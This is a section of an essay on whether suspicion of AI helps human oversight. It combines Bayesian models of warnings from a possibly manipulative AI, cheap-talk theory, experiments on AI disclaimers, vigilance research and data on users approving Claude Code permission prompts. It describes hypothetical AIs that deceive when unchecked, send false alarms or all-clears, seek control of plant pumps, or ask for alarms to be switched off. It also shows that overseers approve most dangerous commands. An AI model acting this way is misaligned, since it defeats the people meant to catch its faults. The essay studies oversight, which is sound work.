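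### What a warning is worth from a source that may be lying

Suppose vigilance fails completely, so the operator cannot tell from a message whether it comes from an honest AI or a manipulator. Before any warning, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sensor is faulty. An honest AI would warn her 90 per cent of the time if the sensor is faulty and 5 per cent of the time if it is sound. A manipulator would warn her half the time in either case.

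If she is sure that the AI is honest, a warning raises the probability of a fault to 67 per cent:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that the AI is honest or a manipulator. The chance of a warning is then the average of the two, which is 70 per cent if the sensor is faulty and 27.5 per cent if it is sound:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.275) ≈ 0.22

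The overseer can't tell an honest warning from a dishonest one, and she thinks the AI may well be a manipulator, but the warning should still more than double her estimate of the probability of a fault. The argument for blanket suspicion fails here because the warnings are still informative. Some of them may be honest, so they are more common when there is a fault.

A cleverer manipulator could change this result by warning her only when nothing is wrong. At even odds, a warning then has a 45 per cent chance of appearing if the sensor is faulty and a 52.5 per cent chance if it is sound. The probability of a fault falls to 8.7 per cent, slightly below where it started. The table shows the probability of a fault after a warning, for different degrees of confidence in the AI:

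| Chance that the AI is honest | Manipulator warns at random | Manipulator warns only when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 22% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

Giving the warning no weight means staying at 10 per cent. If a manipulator would warn at random, this is right only if she is certain that the AI is a manipulator. If a manipulator would warn only when nothing is wrong, it is right when she puts the chance that the AI is honest at about 54 per cent. If she thinks honesty is more likely than that, the warning should worry her, and if she thinks it is less likely, the warning should reassure her a little. Giving the warning no weight therefore relies on an assumption about how likely the AI is to be honest, as much as giving it any other weight does.

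The manipulator that warns only when nothing is wrong would also have a strategy that is hard to sustain. It needs accurate information about the sensor's true state, and an operator who was certain of the pattern could recover that information by treating each warning as an all-clear and each silence as an alarm. To prevent this, the manipulator would have to mix in some true warnings, which would make it more like the one that warns at random.

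She can also use the warning to judge whether the AI is honest. An honest AI would warn her in only 13.5 per cent of cases, while a manipulator that warns at random would do so in 50 per cent. So when a warning arrives, the chance that the AI is honest falls from 50 to 21 per cent. If she then tests the water by hand, that chance rises to 64 per cent if she finds a sensor fault and falls to 9 per cent if she doesn't.

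All of this depends on her estimates, and she may have little idea how likely the AI is to be honest or how a manipulator would behave. That makes precise figures pointless in practice, but not knowing which row of the table applies doesn't justify choosing the last one.

### Cheap talk and evidence

In the example, the manipulator's behaviour was fixed in advance, but a real one might adapt to what its listener believes. Economists have studied this problem in human communication. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what is now called cheap talk, in which speakers face no direct penalty for what they say and nobody can verify it. They showed that how much a listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from hers.

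Suppose a fault can have any seriousness from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the operator wants to match her effort to it. The AI always wants 10 points more effort than she does. If she took its figures at face value, it would report a fault of 40 as 50, so she can't believe exact figures. She can still believe a rougher message, in which the AI calls any fault below 30 "minor" and any above 30 "major". She then matches her effort to the average seriousness of each group, 15 for a minor fault and 65 for a major one.

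The AI now has no reason to lie. For a fault of exactly 30, it would like an effort of 40, which is equally far from her response to "minor" (15) and her response to "major" (65). It prefers the first response for less serious faults and the second for more serious ones. If the AI wanted at least 25 points more effort than she did, even this rough code would fail, because the AI would call every fault major and she would be right to ignore it.

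Possible manipulation is the best theoretical case for giving a speaker's messages no weight, but it holds only if the conflict of interest is large and nobody can check what the speaker claims. Mercier gave 80,000 Hours a biological example. A foetus sends its mother hormones that call for more nourishment, but it would benefit from asking for more regardless of its needs. Both produce large amounts of hormones to counter each other, and the mother ends up giving about as much as she would have anyway. His counterexample is the gazelle that jumps on the spot when it sees wild dogs. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can believe the signal even though the gazelle wants to escape them.

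Checkable claims work more like the gazelle's jump. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Scepticism works well against such speakers because it forces them to disclose the evidence. Suppose an AI wants an operator to skip a test, and it has a calibration record that shows how far the sensor has drifted, on a scale from 0 to 4. The operator tells the AI that she will assume a drift of 4 unless it shows her the record. If the record shows any drift below 4, the AI will disclose it, because it would rather she knew the true drift than assumed the worst.

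The method works only if she knows what the AI would like her to believe, and therefore what "the worst" is. She must also know that the AI has the record and be able to confirm that the record is genuine. Confirming this may be hard if the AI controls the plant's records database.

It also fails if her suspicion is complete, because scepticism draws out evidence only when evidence can overcome it. If she would assume a drift of 4 even after seeing a genuine record of 0, the AI gains nothing by showing it. Open-source maintainers, many of whom had good reason to be tired of AI reports, still accepted AI-discovered bug reports that came with a tested demonstration, much like Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical listener.

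### What the message asks for

How much a false message can hurt depends on what the listener does in response. At the water plant, the response is a five-minute test. Even at a probability of 8.7 per cent, the operator would find one fault in every 11 or 12 tests, which amounts to just under an hour's work per fault. That is still a good bargain. (A 10 per cent chance of a fault would justify a test without any warning. Warnings matter more when faults are so rare that she can't keep testing for them.)

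A manipulator that sends a false warning of this kind gains little more than five minutes of her time. But it could send hundreds, or send one to draw her away from her screen at a bad moment, and both are real dangers for someone alone on a night shift. These dangers justify limiting how often she responds, or having a colleague watch the screen while she does, but not ignoring the first warning.

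The most worrying kind of AI is honest when somebody can check and deceptive only when nobody can, but it is still quite useful here. Its warnings about the chlorine sensor can be checked, so it has good reason to make them accurate, and they deserve the same 67 per cent as an honest AI's. The operator could be wrong to ignore its warnings tonight even if she is right to fear what it will do later.

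But she has to run the test herself. A very persuasive AI might talk her through the procedure and convince her that a bad result was fine. The test protects her only if she can read the result without the AI's help.

Suppose instead that the AI reports the same fault and asks for control of the chlorine pumps, or tells her to switch off the alarm that would stop them. The evidence for the fault hasn't changed, but a false message could now give a manipulator lasting power over the plant. Even if she is 90 per cent sure that the AI is honest, the sensor may well be working, and she couldn't easily undo her decision if she was wrong. She can take the warning seriously by testing the water and still refuse the request.

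The operator should also be more suspicious of a message that asks for control of the pumps than of one that asks for a water test. A manipulator has little to gain from an unnecessary test and a lot to gain from the pumps, so a larger share of the messages that ask for control will come from manipulators. Joan deserves more doubt when she has a print to sell for the same reason. And since the AI may be better at arguing than the operator is at judging arguments, it makes sense for her to decide before the conversation starts that no argument will get it the pumps, and for Alexander to refuse to be convinced.

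A reassurance calls for suspicion too. If the operator is sure that the AI is honest, an all-clear lowers the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If she thinks it is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator that always gives the all-clear, the probability falls only to about 6 per cent. An AI that was hiding a fault would give the same all-clear, and an operator who believed it would not check.

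The hardest case is an urgent warning that calls for disruptive action and that nobody can check in time. For example, an AI monitoring a dam might report that the dam will fail within the hour and that the people below it should leave. A manipulator that wanted to cause chaos might choose this kind of message because nobody could check it before acting. But if the warning is true and people ignore it, many could die.

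Suppose the chance of failure before the warning was 1 in 1,000, and the AI's warnings have the same error rates as at the water plant. If the AI is certainly honest, the chance of failure after a warning is about 1 in 57, so an evacuation is worthwhile if the flood would do more than 57 times as much harm as moving people. If the AI is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator that warns at random, the chance is about 1 in 390. Doubt about the AI's honesty could therefore reasonably decide the matter when an evacuation is itself dangerous. But an official who gave the warning no weight would still put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and would keep people in their homes even if the flood would do 500 times as much harm as moving them.

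## Whether telling people to be suspicious improves their judgement

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, and teachers and employers often tell people to treat AI output with caution. These warnings could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they could just make people quicker to judge any answer wrong. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes cases in which the AI is right. Otherwise, a warning that made people reject every answer would look like a complete success.

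### An instruction to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which 131 people sorted images into two categories. In two experiments, participants classified geometric shapes by colour, proportions and curves. In the other two, they had to tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures. They first sorted 216 images alone, then, in a second session, sorted 216 with advice from what they believed was an AI. The researchers had made up the advice to control its accuracy. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time at the beginning and end, but in the middle its accuracy fell to 75, then 60, then 45 per cent.

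Both groups read that the AI had done very well in tests but might still make errors. The sceptical group also read that some of these errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was useful for spotting the others. They were advised to use the AI but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

The table shows how much the advice changed people's performance compared with working alone. Here d′ measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told good advice from bad.

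| Change in d′ | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| When the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

The sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, a difference unlikely to be chance. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. The instruction therefore did slight harm and had no clear benefit overall. People given the instruction did better in the laboratory version of the shapes task but seemed to do slightly worse in the online version, and neither experiment with photographs showed a benefit.

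This is weaker evidence against suspicion than it may seem, because the instruction hardly made anyone suspicious. The two groups accepted the AI's advice about equally often and reported similar levels of trust and distrust. Comparing individuals gives a better clue to the effect of suspicion. Participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice, but they also gained less from right advice. We would expect this if distrust makes people more ready to reject advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong, although a correlation can't establish that.

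A standard chatbot notice had even less effect on medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the other. Some also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it.

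The students gave the advice about half as much weight as people in similar experiments usually give an adviser. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already thought so little of ChatGPT's advice that a warning could hardly lower its credibility further. It is not clear whether the students were right to resist the advice, because the researchers had deliberately made every case fit both diagnoses.

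A warning changed how pupils at a Japanese school used an AI tutoring system, but it did not drive them away from it. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 pupils who were practising algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. Maddox's hints were always correct.

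The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. They may have wanted to check what Maddox had already told them, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. The extra hints brought no visible benefit, since the groups did not differ significantly in errors or time taken. The result shows that people can respond to a warning about an accurate system by using it more.

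### Warnings about an AI's errors

Warnings had more success in experiments on medical images. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue that contained dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells indicated the disease for half the participants and its absence for the rest. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of cells, so people could learn a consistent bias from it.

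In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also included people who worked without the AI's recommendations.

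Vicente and Matute did measure what happened when the AI was right. The fairest comparison is with samples that had the reverse mixture of cells, 60 per cent of one colour and 40 per cent of the other, because these were also hard to judge by eye:

| Experiment and group | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
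| 1: no information | 29% | 5% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3: no AI | 4% | 13% |

The second experiment is the best evidence that a warning can improve discernment. Warned participants followed the AI's wrong advice much less often and made no more errors when its advice was right. If we treat wrong advice as the signal and calculate d′ from the averages, discernment was about 2.1 without the warning and 2.5 with it. But in the third experiment, the same warning had no significant effect while people had the AI's advice. The same calculation gives about 2.3 without the warning and 2.1 with it.

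The first experiment suggests that wording may matter. People who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the samples. The "80% correct" group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group, so it is hard to say whether emphasising errors works better than stating the same accuracy in positive terms.

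The warnings may also have reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up. In the third experiment, after the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still misjudged the kind of sample it had always got wrong. Unwarned people did so 24 per cent of the time and warned people 15 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from those who had never used it, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether the warnings helped.

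These experiments are weak evidence that warnings are harmless when an AI is right, because the people in them hardly needed the AI. Those who worked alone made about 2 errors in 60 samples, whereas those with the AI made nearly 4, whether or not they had read the warning. Ignoring the AI would probably have halved their errors, since people were right 97 per cent of the time on their own and the AI was right 83 per cent of the time. Suspicion would do much more harm to the judgement of most of the radiologists who read chest X-rays, because their AI was more accurate than they were.

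The participants also seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of those who had used it said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the actual 17 per cent. They still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations. An overseer can therefore know roughly how reliable a system is overall and still fail to spot which of its answers are wrong.

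### Disclaimers on every answer

People can easily forget a warning they read once at the start, so attaching one to every answer might work better. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried this with 400 people, who answered two difficult questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Each person answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

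One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder at the end to verify it, since the model might lack the full context. A third saw highlights on the words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

The table shows the results for the law-school questions, excluding cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The last two columns apply the formulas for discernment and threshold to the averages, with bad advice as the signal. A lower c means more suspicion.

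| Form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

With the disclaimer, people rejected more bad advice and followed good advice slightly more often, so their discernment improved. Highlighting mainly made people more suspicious. They rejected a lot more bad advice but also followed good advice less often, and they rated the AI as less accurate and less helpful than people given plain advice did.

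The disclaimer did not work as well for the jars. If we count people as following the advice when they moved more than halfway towards the AI's number, the share who followed good advice fell from 80 to 74 per cent with the disclaimer, and the share who rejected bad advice rose from 39 to 47 per cent. Discernment was 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it, while the threshold fell from 0.56 to 0.36. These differences were not statistically significant, but they are almost exactly what we would expect if the disclaimer only made people more suspicious.

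One possible explanation is that people could act on the reminder in one task but not in the other. They could check an argument about a law-school question by rereading the question, but they couldn't check a count of beans from a photograph of a jar, because many of the beans were out of sight. Another explanation, from Bo and colleagues, is that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting the AI's answer.

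The success with the law-school questions also needs replicating, because it rests on only two questions and was one of many comparisons, and it was only just significant (p = .04). People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Most people finished the experiment in less than ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time, much as frequent false alarms do.

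An earlier classroom experiment gives similar evidence but can't show whether students became more discerning or only more suspicious. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for an assignment. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. The tutor handled the first question badly, and students who revised their answers with its help scored an average of 0.1 lower out of 1, while becoming more confident. With the reminder, 42 per cent of students left their original answer unchanged, compared with 36 per cent without it. The researchers conclude that disclaimers may reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. But when most of the advice is poor, a student who ignores the tutor does just as well as one who can tell which parts are wrong.

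### Low trust and the use of evidence

Suspicion might improve people's judgement if it led them to look at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 people who had to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the eight claims. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page.

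About 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1. The 27 per cent of right verdicts they didn't use may overstate their disbelief, since someone who chooses to do more research may still think the AI is probably right.

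People who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more often. The correlation was modest, at −0.29, and trust accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in reported use. This is still the best sign in these experiments that distrust can make people more careful, and it suggests that a distrustful overseer may put more work into a decision.

But Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the evidence may have caused the distrust, rather than distrust leading people to check the evidence. The participants' comments support both explanations. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another found the AI less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the documents. An experiment could settle the question by lowering some people's trust at random, then counting how many documents they opened.

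Using more evidence is also not the same as judging better. A distrustful participant might read the documents and recognise a right verdict, or read them only to find reasons to reject it. Overall, people with less trust followed the AI less often. (The paper also gives correlations of the opposite sign within each of the three groups, which can't easily be reconciled with the overall figure, so it would be unwise to build much on this.)

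The experiment's design probably helped distrustful participants check the AI's answers. Warren and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments in which AI answers came with links to outside sources and only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked them. Explanations evidently made checking seem less necessary to some people. When participants saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83 per cent opened all the documents, but only 55 to 57 per cent did when the AI also explained its verdict in words.

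### Warnings to the public

Members of the public rarely receive training or a calibration record. They hear general warnings about fake news, deepfakes and AI, but most of the claims they see are true, so a small rise in suspicion can make them reject many more true claims than false ones. Suppose someone sees 1,000 news items, of which 50 are false, and a warning makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe any item. She will believe 5 fewer false items and 95 fewer true ones. The warning is worthwhile only if believing a false item does more than 19 times as much harm as disbelieving a true one.

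Warnings about misinformation seem to spill over onto true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in false claims but also made true claims less credible. Discernment can still improve if belief in false claims falls further than belief in true ones.

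*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used signal detection methods to reanalyse five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players the tricks people use to spread misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart after the games, but they were more inclined to call everything false.

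This conclusion may not hold for all such training. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon et al., 2025) pooled more than 30 experiments and found that inoculation, which means showing people weakened examples of manipulation in advance, improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. The pooled result deserves more weight than five studies of two games, but it offers limited support for general suspicion because inoculation usually teaches people to recognise particular techniques.

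Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, told some people about manipulated videos before showing them political clips. The information did not help them spot fakes, but it lowered their threshold for calling a video fake, so they were more likely to disbelieve real ones. Such warnings also give politicians a way to escape blame, because a public that expects fakes may believe a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as fake.

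A label on a particular item should be more useful than a general warning about videos, but an "AI-generated" label indicates how the item was made, not whether it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Readers seemed to assume that an AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

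This comes close to blanket suspicion, since people marked down both true and false headlines because of their supposed source. But the effect was small, and readers didn't have to act on the headlines. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would ignore a flood warning with the same label, or believe it slightly less but still move their cars because the consequences of ignoring a real flood are so serious.

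Distrust of AI as a source doesn't guarantee protection from AI-written falsehoods. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Spearing and others, in which researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation written by an AI. People's general trust in AI fell, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning about as much as before. People may therefore become more suspicious of AI in principle without becoming harder to mislead in a particular case, perhaps because fluent, plausible text doesn't remind them of the general warning.

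### Why some warnings help more than others

A notice that appears on every answer can't by itself help anyone identify which answers are wrong. It is equally likely to accompany a right answer and a wrong one, so by Bayes' rule it should not change how likely an answer seems to be right to someone who already knows how reliable the system is. The notice is useful to someone who overestimates the system, but what she learns applies equally to all its answers.

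A notice can help an overseer judge a particular answer if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and flags 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones as uncertain. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so a flagged answer has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Of the 850 unflagged answers, only 40 are wrong, or about 5 per cent. An overseer who checks only the flagged answers can catch 60 per cent of the errors by examining 15 per cent of the output.

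The evidence on specific warnings is limited but encouraging. In their review of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They contrast these with an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which reading descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately across three kinds of task. According to UC Irvine (2025), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that phrases expressing uncertainty also helped people judge the accuracy of language models' answers, which they generally overestimate. For this to work, the phrases have to match the model's actual confidence.

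People need to be able to interpret a warning, however specific it is. In the experiment with law-school questions, the highlighting marked the individual words that the model had been least likely to choose, but an unlikely word can appear in a true claim. Participants did not know how the highlighted words had been selected, so they may reasonably have taken a lot of red text as a sign that the whole answer was poor.

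A general warning can still improve discernment if it makes people check, because checking supplies the missing information. This may explain why a bare reminder to verify did better than highlighting on the law-school questions, and why warnings worked in two of the three experiments with tissue samples, where everything people needed to catch the AI's errors was on the screen. But it doesn't explain why the sceptical instruction helped participants in the shape-sorting task in the laboratory but not online, since both groups had also learned what they needed to check the AI's advice.

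The effort checking takes probably matters as much as whether checking is possible. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on incorrect answers when an AI cites its sources, whereas explanations alone can make them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. If so, printing instructions for the five-minute hand test next to each sensor warning would help the water plant operator more than a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

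It is less clear whether warnings need repeating. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction before the task and suggest that a constant disclaimer might have worked better, as one did for the law-school questions. But the tissue-sample warnings appeared only at the start and worked in two of three experiments. None of these researchers showed the same warning once to some people and repeatedly to others, so differences between the tasks could explain the results.

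Even long training in the weaknesses of AI may leave people vulnerable to plausible errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did so. The researchers planted serious errors in the ChatGPT suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. The trial did not include untrained physicians, who might have done worse still.

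## Whether suspicion makes people stop overseeing

An overseer who distrusts an AI may reject too much of its sound output, but she will still catch some of its faults unless she stops watching. Suspicion could lead her to stop by exhausting her with endless checks, making her refuse to work with AI at all, or convincing her that nobody can control it. Researchers have rarely tested these possibilities directly, so much of the evidence comes from research on other topics, such as radar watches, baggage screening and online privacy.

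### Long watches for rare faults

Someone who trusts no AI output would naturally try to check all of it, but the operator at the water plant couldn't keep this up. If the AI reported on 20 sensors every hour and each hand test took five minutes, she would need 100 minutes of testing for every hour of her shift. Other checks take only seconds, but if the AI is reliable, nearly all of them will find no errors, and people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen.

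The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in 1948. During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a clock face and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments confirmed this vigilance decrement and found that most of the decline happens within 20 to 35 minutes. (Epistemic vigilance is a different thing, since it concerns whether to believe what somebody says.)

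Telling people to concentrate doesn't seem to help. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance over time, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Urging an overseer to suspect everything may therefore do little to keep her alert through a night shift.

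Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. People may get worse at telling signals from everything else, become less willing to report a signal, or stop paying attention for short periods. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggests that people might report less because they overestimate how common signals are at first, then respond less often as they learn how rare they are. A suspicious overseer of a good AI also expects too many faults. If she learns from experience, she will report fewer faults over time, as the observers in those studies did. Otherwise, she may keep looking hard, but she will also keep rejecting sound output.

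Rare targets are hard to find even in a short session. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. This pattern, called the prevalence effect, implies that as an AI improves, its overseer will miss a larger share of the remaining faults, though fewer in total. At these rates, an overseer checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of 500 faults from a terrible system and 3 of 10 from a good one.

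The effect also applies to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An AI can go wrong in many ways, so an overseer who sees faults every day may still miss a kind she rarely sees.

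### Why people miss rare targets

People sometimes miss a target because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to search for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects, and warned them against answering "no tool" automatically. When only 2 per cent of the pictures contained a tool, participants who couldn't change an answer missed 31 per cent of the tools, while those who could correct their previous answer missed only 10 per cent, because they had often noticed the tool just after answering. An undo button might help someone overseeing an AI in the same way, but not if the AI has already done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

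Boredom may explain many of the other misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

It is less clear how far this applies to professionals. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while people in their experiment took less than three seconds per picture. They cite a study in which rarity did not significantly affect how accurately radiologists detected disease. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Checking an AI's reasoning also differs from searching a picture, and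 it may hold people's attention better.

Suspicion might even protect people from the prevalence effect, because a suspicious overseer believes that faults are common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers planted extra ones among the pictures and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit seems to have come from participants' belief that targets were more common, rather than from the feedback alone. But planting one kind of target, the letter T, did little to help people find another, the letter O. A vague belief that AI is full of faults may therefore help less than expecting a particular kind of fault.

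Believing that faults are common may also lead to more false alarms. An earlier study by Wolfe and others tested seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets improved detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that these bursts also increased false alarms, but Becker and colleagues found no such increase. In some tasks, people count more things as targets when targets become rare. Cox (2026) contrasts this effect with the prevalence effect in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. A suspicious overseer who did this might treat harmless oddities as faults.

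### Clicking through permission prompts

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, provide more direct evidence about checking everything. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve its actions one by one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests.

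That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they had not stopped judging its work. They may have focused on the decisions that seemed to need their attention.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews commands instead of a person, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

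If the testers rejected 3 per cent of safe commands, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests in general, their discernment (d′) was roughly 0.8 and their threshold roughly 1.5. That would make them even more trusting than the trusting overseer, whose threshold was 1. A rule that treats every action as suspect can evidently lead people to approve almost everything.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify the switch to auto mode. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may not be due to fatigue alone, because after 50 harmless requests testers could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too.

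But a person who checks fewer commands could easily catch more of the dangerous ones. If a fifth of the commands look risky, and that fifth includes half of the dangerous ones, a person who reviewed only the risky-looking commands would match the testers by catching 27 per cent of the dangerous commands she saw. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

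According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had already either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Like the managers who silenced alarms to avoid false ones, these users removed the useful permission requests along with the needless ones.

But people can approve fewer actions in advance and still oversee an AI. An earlier Anthropic study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving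 each step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

The Decoder was less impressed, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. We would also expect some increase in interruptions if people simply stopped using the approval request to object. The comparison shows only a correlation, and the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many faults people caught or missed. Anthropic adds that some users may have changed the default settings just to suit their preferences.

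The best-supported way suspicion could weaken oversight is by exhausting the people who do the checking, but the evidence concerns the effects of a rule requiring checks rather than of a suspicious attitude. Claude Code asked all users for permission, however much they trusted it, and a user who was deeply suspicious of AI might have read the fiftieth request more carefully than the others did. Such a rule can also stay in place after the suspicion behind it has faded. If a nervous manager orders staff to approve every AI action by hand, she can truthfully report that a person approved each one, even if the staff stopped reading them long ago.

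### People who refuse to use AI

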